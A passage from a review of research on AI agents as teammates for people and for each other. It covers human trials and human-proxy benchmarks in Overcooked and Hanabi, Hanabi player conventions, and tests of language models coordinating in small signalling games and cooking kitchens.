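| Trial | People | Games per person | Kitchens per person | Length of a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 20 | 5 | 300 steps, one minute |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | about 9 | not clearly stated | one minute |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | 1 | 200 steps |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 35 | 5 | one minute |

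Such short games allow only a few deliveries. Strouse and colleagues paid participants $0.10 per soup, and the average bonus of $6.74 corresponds to between three and four soups per game. At 20 points per soup, GAMMA's gain of 4.9 points over MEP in Counter Circuit is about a quarter of a soup. Larger differences, such as that between MEP and fictitious co-play in the same trial, are much harder to dismiss.

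One short game with each agent is a reasonable test of first meetings. It gives little evidence about how well a person and an agent play once they are used to each other, which took several episodes in Biswas and colleagues' trial of NestRL. Liang and colleagues observed that people also get better at the game itself during a trial. Randomising the order of the agents stops this from favouring one of them, but it adds noise.

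Many of the participants were beginners. In Liang and colleagues' trial, about half described themselves as new to Overcooked. An agent can earn a good score with a beginner by doing most of the work itself, but it might waste an expert's abilities, as ZSC-Eval's results with expert partners suggest. None of the four trials was designed to compare experts with beginners.

The choice of kitchens also limits the conclusions. Counter Circuit appears in all four trials and Coordination Ring in three, partly because they separate the methods well. This makes them useful for ranking methods, but results from them probably exaggerate how much the choice of method matters in an average kitchen. People played with Zhang and colleagues' agent in the original kitchens, which were new to it, but not in the 100 generated ones.

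Rankings also change when another team rebuilds a method. Fictitious co-play ranked first in Strouse and colleagues' trial but last in the Counter Circuit kitchen in Liang and colleagues' trial. Liang and colleagues' smaller population is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because in Strouse and colleagues' own tests, cutting the runs from 32 to eight lowered the score with a human proxy by only 14 per cent. The two versions also differed in their networks, their learning algorithms and what their agents could see. A low score for an older method in a newer paper may therefore reflect the rebuilt version more than the original idea.

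Cross Environment Co-Play and state blocking each did best in the trial run by their own team, but neither trial included the other method, so it is unknown which makes a better partner for people.

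## Hanabi with human teammates and their imitations

People can often work around a rigid partner in Overcooked, but in Hanabi they also have to figure out what the partner meant by each hint.

### The other-play trial

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. Some decks are much harder than others, so the researchers used each of 20 decks for two games, one with each agent, played by different people.

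The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The other-play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two (p = .004). These scores include points from games in which the team lost all its lives. Under strict scoring, which counts those games as zero, the self-play agent could have averaged at most 3.75, because only three of its games ended with a life left.

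Even with only 20 people, so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial tested only one agent from each method, and another self-play run might have produced codes that people found easier to follow. Hu and colleagues also trained the other-play agent themselves but downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project, so other differences in training may have contributed. The result is good evidence that this other-play agent was the better partner for casual players meeting it for the first time, but weak evidence about the two methods in general. It provides no evidence about experts or about partners who have had time to get used to each other.

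The other-play agent's score was also not unusual for a program designed to play with people. Hu and colleagues mention a hand-written program from 2017 that averaged about 15 points with a different group of players.

The self-play agent's good cross-play scores with other training runs had evidently not prepared it for human partners.

### Score and preference

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports people's opinions as well as their scores. The 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with Hu and colleagues' other-play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program. The researchers varied the order of the agents, and participants did not know which was which. Participants answered questions after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

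The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), although a trial of this size could have missed a moderate difference. Siu and colleagues did not match the decks, which adds noise. (They wanted to avoid what they saw as a flaw in the other-play trial, that it had used only two decks, but Hu and colleagues report results for 20.)

People clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it more reliable and the better Hanabi player. Only the comparison of mental workload favoured neither agent.

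Three participants scored 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored a total of 70 points in three games with the other-play agent and 35 in three with SmartBot.

Human players judge a partner by its moves as well as by the final score. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Each hint uses up a token, so a partner who ignores it seems careless even if the team scores well. Some participants found the agent undemanding only because they had given up trying to work with it.

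Of the 29 participants, 19 rated their own experience above 5 on a seven-point scale. These experienced players gave the other-play agent much lower marks than novices did for teamwork, mutual understanding and comfort, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult when a partner's hints have unfamiliar meanings.

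Hanabi players also prepare to play with people they know more often than with strangers, the case other-play assumes. They agree on conventions before a game and discuss mistakes afterwards.

### What people want from a teammate

A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), looked for features of an agent that predict how people will rate it. The researchers tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each was practice. The agents were a random player, two hand-written programs, an other-play agent, three levels of off-belief learning, and Any-Play, which uses an extra reward to encourage varied play during training. The researchers combined each person's answers to six questions into a teamwork rating.

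The team's score predicted this rating only weakly. The correlation was 0.35 with the random player included and 0.20 without it, so without that player scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other kinds of agent did not predict its rating once the random player was left out. The other-play and Any-Play agents had the highest such averages, about 16 points each, but people rated them poorly. Off-belief agents, which also learn, received some of the highest ratings, so people do not dislike learning agents in general.

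Visible blunders seemed to matter. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's move looked questionable. The card was already known to be unplayable in 43 per cent of the presses that followed an agent's play, and known to be playable in 13 per cent of those that followed a discard.

Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. This figure calls for caution because only the random player made this mistake in more than 0.5 per cent of its moves. Each agent also has only one error rate, so the estimate depends on differences among seven agents, however many people rated them.

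Participants in the study rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly, which did not clearly repeat the earlier preference for SmartBot. A difference in experience might explain this, since novices in the 2021 trial had also rated the two agents about equally, and most of the later participants came from a general pool of research volunteers.

### The conventions a newcomer must fit

Experienced players expect a partner to follow conventions that are not in the rules. Board Game Arena, a website where people play Hanabi, warns that games go badly when teammates interpret hints very differently. The host of a game there can announce which convention the table will use, or leave it unspecified.

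One option is the system of the H-Group, an online community that began in 2016 and documents its conventions on its website. Newcomers start with *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour, and can then work through a series of levels. There were 25 levels when Chen (2023) described learning them in *the depth of hanabi*.

A central rule is the good touch principle: players should give hints only about cards that the team will eventually play. A player can therefore assume that any hinted card is useful. willflame14's *Basic Principles* gives an example. The green stack has reached 3, and Alice holds a card that she knows is green but neither a 3 nor a 5. Without the principle, she could only narrow it down to a 1, a 2 or a 4. Only the 4 is still useful, so she plays the card as the green 4. If her partner were an agent that had never learned the principle, it might have hinted at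 a useless green 1, and the team would lose a life when she played it.

Players also need to know whether a hint means "play this" or "keep this". In the H-Group's system, a player with nothing better to do discards the oldest card that no hint has pointed out, called the chop. According to the group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint that includes the chop is mainly about that card and may be a warning not to discard it. Any other hint normally means that the newest of the cards it points out for the first time can be played.

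A hint can warn a teammate not to discard a card, as in this example from Board Game Arena. Every stack has reached 1 except white, which is empty. Cathy's oldest card is a white 2, and the other white 2 is in the discard pile. Bob tells her that her oldest card is a 2. Most 2s are playable, so a newcomer might play it, which would lose a life and make it impossible to score more than one point in white. Cathy knows that she would otherwise have discarded this card next, and she can see the other white 2 in the discard pile. She concludes that Bob wants her to keep her card.

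Other groups give the same hints different meanings. In Referential Sieve, a system that willflame14 describes in *Level 1*, a hint about one card is usually an instruction about the card beside it. Suppose a player holds five cards, ordered from newest to oldest, and the first hint of the game points only to the third card. The two systems interpret the hint as follows, unless the hint itself shows that a card is playable or useless.

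| Hint about the third card | H-Group | Referential Sieve |
|---|---|---|
| its colour | play the third card | play the second card |
| its rank, other than 5 | play the third card | discard the fourth card |

Both systems use the good touch principle, but their default discards also differ: H-Group players discard their oldest unhinted card, while Referential Sieve players discard their newest card, as Foerster and colleagues' learned agents did. A habit that looks inhuman to one group may therefore be normal in another. Even within Referential Sieve, some pairs of regular partners have their own rules, which *Team Agreements in 2p Ref Sieve* records.

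Conventions can improve results. Chen's early games, in which a hint meant roughly "play all of these", rarely ended with a perfect score. After learning the H-Group's basic conventions, Chen found that a careful team could score perfectly more often than not. A player who commented on Chen's post had tracked about 200 games and put the best players' rate of perfect scores at 80 to 83 per cent. But strong players do not always choose the most efficient hint, because of what Chen describes as a "clarity principle", under which a clever hint is not worth giving if teammates may not understand it.

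### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tests agents with human proxies instead of people. Its designers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, the website where the H-Group plays. All the games follow H-Group conventions, although players differ in how many conventions they know and how they combine them.

The designers first used behaviour cloning to train networks with memory. The clones played poorly in positions that were rare in the recordings. Two-player clones averaged about 19 points with copies of themselves, but three-player clones averaged only 5 to 7 and scored zero in about 70 per cent of games.

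The designers then continued training each clone by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human habits. The training minimises

(1 − λ) L_SP + λ KL( π_clone(· | τ) ‖ π_proxy(· | τ) ),

where L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss and

KL( π_clone ‖ π_proxy ) = Σₐ π_clone(a | τ) log [ π_clone(a | τ) / π_proxy(a | τ) ].

The penalty is zero when the proxy chooses actions with the same probabilities as the clone, and large when the proxy rarely takes an action that the clone often takes. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. When the designers set it to zero, the agents drifted from human conventions and coordinated badly with the proxies.

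This produced two proxies for two-player games, which averaged between 22.5 and 23 points, and two for three-player games, which averaged about 21. The proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.5 per cent of games.

To check that the proxies still played like people, the designers tested how well the proxies predicted human moves in games kept out of training. In two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63 per cent of the time, and their four most likely actions included it 95 per cent of the time. The clones' first choice matched 67 per cent of the time. With three players, the proxies' first choice was right about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the clones.

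The proxies also gave hints roughly as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. These two averages are a weak check, because agents with quite different conventions could match on both. Finally, the designers paired proxies with clones. The games tended to go either very well or very badly, which suggests that the two shared conventions but the clones played poorly in unfamiliar positions.

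The challenge releases only 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The limit encourages methods that need little human data, since most tasks lack large collections of human play. The designers withhold the other games and the proxies to stop researchers from fitting agents to the test partners.

Researchers have to test their agents through an online service. They register an evaluation in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The service shows the agent only what a player in its seat could see, then posts the mean and median scores on a public leaderboard. Researchers can also test how well their agents predict human moves in games that the designers have kept private.

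The table lists the mean and median scores, in that order, from the challenge's 2025 launch under strict scoring. The last two rows are reference points that are not restricted to the released games.

| Agent | Released human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | no | 21.04 / 22 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | yes | 19.41 / 20 | 11.89 / 12 |
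| Fictitious co-play | no | 14.01 / 16 | 11.55 / 6 |
| Other-play | no | 13.91 / 19 | 12.87 / 18 |
| Clone with penalised self-play | yes | 12.76 / 15 | 14.03 / 16 |
| Self-play | no | 10.16 / 14 | 6.34 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-Group conventions | no | 9.91 / 0 | 14.62 / 18 |
| Clone | yes | 2.12 / 0 | 3.31 / 0 |
| *Proxies with their own copies* | all games | 22.76 / 23 | 20.86 / 21 |
| *Best response to a clone of the full dataset* | all games | 22.59 / 23 | 18.80 / 19 |

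The best two-player agent, trained with off-belief learning, used no human data. It came within two points of the proxies' own average, although its training had not included H-Group conventions. With three players, DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, scored highest, but it played only 100 games and its lead was small.

Other-play's median score is five points higher than its mean in both settings. It often played well with the proxies, but in a large share of games the team lost all three lives and scored zero.

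Human data can still help if there is enough of it. An agent that practised with a clone trained on the full dataset outscored one that practised with a clone trained on the released games, by about three points in two-player games and seven in three-player games. Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because the full-data clone and the proxies learned from the same recordings.

Some of the other comparisons are less reliable. The designers trained only one fictitious co-play agent and one self-play agent, so an unlucky run could have lowered either score. Several baselines also lacked memory, which the clones and proxies had.

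### Whether proxies predict results with people

The limited evidence gives the proxies some support. Off-belief learning scored highest with them and was also among the agents that people rated highest in 2025, while other-play did much worse in both cases. But this compares scores with opinions, the agents were trained separately, and the two groups of players were quite different.

The proxies imitate a select group of players. Their two-player training games average 23.09 points, while *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on the same website. None of the challenge's training games has a score of zero, so they apparently include no games lost under strict scoring. Bard and colleagues had noticed that online records are also biased because players often abandon a game once a perfect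 score is out of reach. An agent that does well with the proxies has therefore shown that it can play with skilled users of one set of conventions. It might still be a poor partner for the members of Hu and colleagues' board game club, or for a pair who use Referential Sieve.

Even as imitations of H-Group players, the proxies may be least accurate when a partner is hard to understand. The designers argue that a proxy can respond to a strange move because its network takes the whole game into account. But everyone in the recordings followed H-Group conventions, so the proxies had few examples of how people react to a partner who ignores them. A person might switch to simpler hints or stop trusting the partner's. The prediction tests don't measure how well the proxies imitate these reactions, since they use positions from games between people.

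Like the Overcooked clones, the proxies do not learn a partner's habits from one game to the next. But in Siu and colleagues' 2021 trial, scores were higher in the last three games than in the first three, which suggests that people were learning. Tests with a proxy also don't measure whether people like an agent as a partner, so an agent could rank highly in them even if people would refuse to play with it.

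In Overcooked, Wang and colleagues compared how the same methods ranked when paired with proxies and when paired with people. The two rankings agreed closely in one kitchen and less in another. The Hanabi challenge has not yet had such a test. Its designers call for trials in which people play with the proxies and with other people, to find out whether both kinds of partner feel similar to play with and lead to similar scores.

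## Tests of language models as teammates

The agents in most of the earlier experiments learned a game by playing it many thousands of times, but a language model can join a game without practice. It takes the rules and the current position as text and replies with a move. Its network does not change during play, so it can use earlier events only if they appear in the text it receives.

Unlike self-play agents, copies of a language model have usually had no chance to develop a private code for a particular game. They share training text that includes a great deal of human writing and probably some Hanabi strategy guides. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same material and may start with similar human habits. They also have information that other-play is designed to hide. An other-play agent treats red and blue as interchangeable, whereas a language model has learned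 how people use both words.

Hayler and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a model as a player. A text agent reads the position and chooses one move at a time. A code agent writes a program before the game, with one part for each player. In self-play, the two parts of one program play together. In cross-play, a part of one program plays with a part of another, and the two programs may come from the same model or different ones. For text agents, self-play means two copies of one model, and cross-play means two different models.

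### Full games of Hanabi

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* reports scores for 17 models in full games of Hanabi. Each team had two to five copies of one model, and every model played the same ten decks at each team size. The researchers used partial scoring, so teams kept their points after losing their last life. All 17 models played with the prompts called Watson and Sherlock, and four of the best also played with one called Mycroft.

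| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Watson | the position, the teammates' cards, and what hints have directly identified |
| Sherlock | the same, plus a list of what each card could still be, strategy advice, and an instruction to estimate probabilities |
| Mycroft | the position and the model's own notes from its previous turn, with no ready-made deductions |

Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a teammate points out the red card. Watson records that the second card is red. Sherlock also records that the first card is not red. With Mycroft, the model has to work this out and write it down for later.

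Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, generally averaged more than 13 points even with Watson. Other models averaged fewer than 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, and Grok-3-mini reached 18.0 in three-player games with Sherlock. The researchers estimated that experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23, and specialised programs average more than 24 in self-play.

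Extra information did not help every model. Sherlock raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by an average of 2.7 points, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. All but one of the models without a reasoning step did worse with Sherlock, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points. Mycroft lowered scores compared with Sherlock, by about 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of that loss probably came from models failing to keep track of what earlier hints had ruled out, as Mycroft required.

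Given the same instructions, copies of different models also developed different playing styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then played cautiously, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives.

The strongest models in this study are from the generation of o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5, all released in 2025. Several newer generations have followed, so 15 to 18 points is not a current limit. A single model's score also depends heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 6 points in two-player games on an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 in this study with a simple prompt.

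### Training on other models' games

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on records from these games. Training it to imitate o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21 per cent. Reinforcement learning worked far better. It rewarded Qwen3-4B according to ratings, from −1 to 1, that a language model gave to the legal moves in each position.

With Sherlock, this raised its average by 7.5 points, or 156 per cent, to about 12.3. That was 4.2 points above GPT-4.1, the best of the models without a reasoning step, and about three points below o4-mini. With Mycroft, the average rose by 6.6 points to only about 8.3. The percentage gains are large partly because the untrained model played so badly. These averages come from five games at each team size, on decks that were not in the training data.

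Some of the improvement carried over to another shared-reward game. Ten copies of the model each name a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. In two sets of 200 games, the trained model won 73.0 and 71.5 per cent, compared with 61.0 and 60.5 before training. This is evidence that copies of the model work together better after training, but it doesn't show whether the trained model is easier for other models to play with.

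### Mixed Hanabi teams

To test cross-play, the researchers put one Grok-3-mini agent in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini agents. With the Mycroft prompt, teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two. Even when Grok-3-mini took only one turn in five, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

Two agents that each play well after self-play training can score almost nothing together. If Grok-3-mini and o4-mini had relied on incompatible conventions, their mixed teams would probably have done worse than either model's own teams. The models may have used hints mostly for their literal content, or learned similar conventions from human writing.

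*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* describes cross-play scores as rising smoothly with capability, but the experiment covers only one pair of models, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. Both models received the same type of prompt, with the same format for notes and moves. Agents from independent developers might not share a prompt type or format.

### Opposite signals in Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues used nine much smaller games, each designed to isolate one difficulty. In the prompts, they explained that a player's partner might be an independently developed agent and asked for strategies that would work with such a partner.

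In Cat and Dog, strangers do best by removing the wall for a guaranteed 5 points instead of signalling with the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that any code would be arbitrary, but still used "light on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it "natural" for "light on" to mean a dog. Its reasoning did not mention bailing out, which would have avoided the team's 10-point loss.

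Gemini used its code consistently, so two copies of it could coordinate. Other models had no consistent code, even with copies of themselves. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from this signal, so his guess is worth zero on average.

GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in only about 5 per cent. A model with a consistent code could have used this information to earn 10 points. GPT-5.2 became more willing to signal, but it turned the light on for both animals, so its partner could not use the light to tell them apart.

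Small changes in wording also affected play, although the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light than when it was between "on" and "off". In a German translation, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game immediately for 1 point.

These errors have at least two possible causes. A model may fail to detect that it and its partner have no agreed code, or it may detect this but wrongly predict how the partner will read the signal. Hayler and colleagues say that their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The models also seemed to avoid removing the wall because doing so loses 5 points.

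### Newer models and longer reasoning

Newer models are not consistently better at this game. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall when playing Alice, with different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, Grok 4.5 somewhat and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. Even with high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Among the Gemini models, by contrast, the older Gemini 3 Pro used the light, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned exactly 5 points in all 20 of its games as Alice, which means it removed the wall every time.

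Larger models did not always do better either. Qwen3-14B removed the wall in more than 95 per cent of cases, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking signalled instead. But Qwen3-14B played much worse when the researchers switched its reasoning off, so some reasoning was clearly useful.

Hayler and colleagues report that longer reasoning made smaller models' results worse because the models more often imagined a shared code. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.2 points with low effort to 0.9 with high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast's averages of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 show no clear trend, since each has a margin of error of about one point.

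### Programs written by language models

Code agents showed the same gap between self-play and cross-play as trained agents. The table gives averages for programs written by five models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Game | Two parts of one program | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
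| Ten-round signalling game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

A model that writes both parts of a program can make them match, as in self-play training. In Cat and Dog, Gemini's programs always used the same code and scored 10 when paired with one another, while Claude's averaged −7.5. Each model wrote only six programs, but the contrast shows that models differ in how consistently they choose a code.

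The ten-round signalling game repeats Cat and Dog with levers instead of animals. Alice knows whether the blue or the red lever is correct and can show Bob a square or a circle. Grok's programs matched shapes to levers in the order the prompt listed them, so "square" meant blue. Gemini's used alphabetical order, so "circle" meant blue. DeepSeek's first revealed the correct lever, then used "square" for "same as last time" and "circle" for "changed". Each rule is sensible, but none works with the others unless the program detects the mismatch and adapts.

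A language model that writes a strategy from the rules can work out both players' parts together, which is an advantage over learning by trial and error. In another game, Bob controls a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Only Alice can see which, and she can jump before Bob decides. If she jumps only for the trampoline, Bob knows to pull the lever when she jumps. Standard learning algorithms often settle on never jumping and never pulling, because neither player gains by changing alone, but the language models found the better strategy.

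### When names help and when they mislead

Names can help players settle on the same strategy when the rules make several equally good. In Tiny Hanabi, each player receives card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice and responds. They can always earn 8 points by both choosing B, or 10 by using the first player's choice to signal a card.

Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs so that two codes were equally good. A method that ignores names would choose the safe option, worth 8 points. The language models mostly used A to mean card 1 and C to mean card 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points.

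Following alphabetical order was useful as a tie-breaker, but it did harm in the original version, where some programs put it ahead of the payoffs. The only code that always earns 10 points in that version is A for card 2 and C for card 1. GPT-5.2 worked this out from the payoffs, while Claude Opus 4.5 called "A for 1, B for 2" natural. Programs by different models averaged 6.5 points, less than the safe choice would have earned.

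In the lever game with the red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the slightly higher reward.

Text agents did much better in Hint-Guess, where players can interpret clues with something close to everyday reasoning. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and must show one of their own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds a red circle and a blue square, and the hinter holds a red circle and a green triangle. If the target were the red circle, the hinter would show the matching card. A hinter who shows the green triangle therefore means the blue square, although the two cards have nothing in common.

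Four language models, paired with one another, won every game in three types of situation like this and 92 per cent in the hardest type, which is a strong result for cross-play without any training. Code agents did poorly in Hint-Guess because they used alphabetical order or the cards' positions. Shared knowledge of human habits thus helped the models much more when they reasoned about the current position than when they wrote a general program beforehand.

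### Agreeing on written principles

Designers of language-model agents could agree on a short text to include in every prompt, which Hayler and colleagues call a coordination-friendly definition. Agreeing on this text is the language-model equivalent of agreeing on a training method in zero-shot coordination. They wrote one version by hand, instructing agents to avoid any signal that could just as well mean something else and any division of roles that could just as well be reversed. It does not name a game or prescribe a particular move.

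In one test of Cat and Dog, the principles worked in every game. Four models played in all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob and always earned 5 points. Without the principles, they averaged 3.3. The average was 4.3 when the models saw examples of good coordination in three other games, but five games per combination are too few to establish that small gain.

Results varied more across the full set of games. The table gives the average score and failure rate for two copies of the same model. A failure is a score at or below a limit set for each game, such as zero in Cat and Dog.

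| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok with principles | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.8 / 53% | 5.0 / 0% | 4.5 / 9% | 5.0 / 0% |
| Ten-round signalling game | 95.8 / 4% | 50.0 / 0% | 82.7 / 16% | 50.0 / 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.4 / 23% | 8.2 / 5% | 8.9 / 10% | 7.6 / 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes | 7.8 / 21% | 7.8 / 3% | 7.9 / 20% | 7.2 / 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 / 14% | −15.9 / 30% | −13.0 / 10% | −13.7 / 10% |

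The principles reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. But they cut Grok's score almost in half in the ten-round game. Its copies paid to reveal the correct lever every time, for 5 points a round, and never developed a code.

That is too cautious even for strangers. Suppose Alice keeps to one code and Bob guesses its meaning in the first round. Half the time he is right and the team earns 100 points. Otherwise the team loses 10 points, Bob switches to the other meaning, and they earn 90 over the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 80. The average total is 90, compared with 50 for playing safe. This works only if Bob alone adapts, since the players could clash again if Alice changed her code at the same time.

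The principles had a different side effect in Brittle Bridge, where two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. The penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points. With the principles, copies of Grok avoided the collapse but often waited for each other to go first, so they failed more often but lost far fewer points each time.

The principles can also undermine a useful focal point. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, they lowered the cross-play average for programs by different models from 9.5 to 7.1, below the 8 points from the safe option. With the principles, the programs by Gemini and DeepSeek scored exactly 8 in self-play, which suggests that they had switched to the safe option, while other models' programs still used signals.

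Hayler and colleagues also let one model revise the principles automatically and kept versions that improved cross-play between Grok's programs in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting text was about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one and begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It worked better than the hand-written version when Grok played as a text agent, and brought modest gains when programs written by different models played together. A principle for repeated games would also need to specify when a trial signal is worth the risk.

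### Capability in large and small games

Hayler and colleagues find no reliable link between capability and coordination, whereas *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* finds that a stronger model improves a mixed Hanabi team. Both can be right because "stronger" means a higher self-play score in the Hanabi experiment and greater general ability in the comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Individual skill also matters more in full Hanabi than in Cat and Dog. In full Hanabi, a player helps the team by remembering hints, counting discards and avoiding bad plays, whatever the partner's conventions. In Cat and Dog, any capable model can understand every move, so the result depends almost entirely on what it expects its partner to understand. Adding a better card player can therefore raise a Hanabi score even if that player is no better at predicting what its partner will understand.

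Partial scoring may also hide part of that problem, because a team keeps the points it already has when a misread hint ends the game. Hayler and colleagues make this criticism and also object that the best Hanabi scores rely on deductions supplied by a program. The second objection does not apply to the mixed teams, which used Mycroft and had to make their own deductions.

Hayler and colleagues tested text agents on a reduced form of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens, one life and a maximum score of 9. The agents scored well below the 7.7 reached by agents trained with high entropy. Most failures occurred because the agents assumed different conventions, and neither of two versions of written principles raised the scores.

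In one game, the yellow stack had reached 1. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and a playable red 1 that had received no hints. Gemini 3 Pro hinted at both 1s, expecting GPT-5.2 to play the newly identified card. But GPT-5.2 assumed the good touch principle, under which players hint only at useful cards, and played the card identified earlier, the yellow 1. The team lost its only life and scored zero.

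Gemini's intended meaning was close to the H-Group's rule that a hint concerns newly identified cards, while GPT-5.2 relied on another part of the same system. Human conventions are therefore not enough for coordination if two models apply different parts of them. Testing many pairs of newer models in full Hanabi, under both scoring rules, would show how often such clashes affect the score alongside ordinary playing skill.

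### Overcooked with one model controlling both cooks

In *DUOCOOK*, Jiao, Regmi and colleagues (2026) tested five models that take images as well as text. Some of the 20 kitchens have shared equipment, moving counters or floors, or separate work areas. One model controls both cooks, but the program prompts it separately for each cook's next action. The model receives a labelled picture of the kitchen from above and chooses an action and a square. The game handles the walking and pauses while the model reasons.

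Each game has four orders. The table gives the share of orders completed and "aim accuracy", the share of commands that name a possible action and a square at or next to the right place. All the models used low reasoning effort and played each kitchen once in the main test.

| Controller | Orders completed | Aim accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 84.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.8% | 75.6% |
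| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.5% | 49.7% |
| Hand-written program | 21.3% | not applicable |

The models made no correct delivery in 47 of their 100 games and never completed all four orders. Reading the image was clearly part of the difficulty, since even GPT-6 Astra's commands were invalid about 15 per cent of the time. It was not the only difficulty, since Claude Opus 5 aimed much better than Qwen3.8-27B but completed fewer orders. The hand-written program knew every station's exact location but still completed only 21.3 per cent of its orders, because it also had to schedule the work well.

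In the three kitchens where neither cook could complete a dish alone, GPT-6 Astra completed seven of 12 orders. This was a higher share than its overall average, so passing items between cooks does not seem to have been its main problem. The hand-written program completed one order in these kitchens, probably because it gave handovers the lowest priority.

Jiao and colleagues also gave the cooks a shared notebook for recording what they had seen. If many failures had occurred because the cooks didn't know what their teammates had seen, the notebook should have helped. Its effect ranged from a loss of 5.8 points to a gain of 5.2, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For two models, aim accuracy fell by about 9 or 10 percentage points, perhaps because writing notes interfered with choosing commands.

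Another test used instructions shortened from about 3,600 words to 440. GPT-6 Astra completed 21 orders instead of 31, and Gemini completed three instead of ten, while the other models' results changed little. The short version removed strategy advice, equipment descriptions and information about the other cook all at once, so the test does not show which of these mattered. There was no test without images.

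DuoCook is therefore mainly a test of vision and scheduling. Two cooks divide the work, but the same model decides for both under the same instructions, so a good score would not show that the model could work with a different one.

### Overcooked with two models that can talk

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each cook its own language model, in a kitchen based on the Forced Coordination layout. Alice has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while Bob has the pot, oven and delivery area. They share only a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe, so they have to send messages and pass items across the counter.

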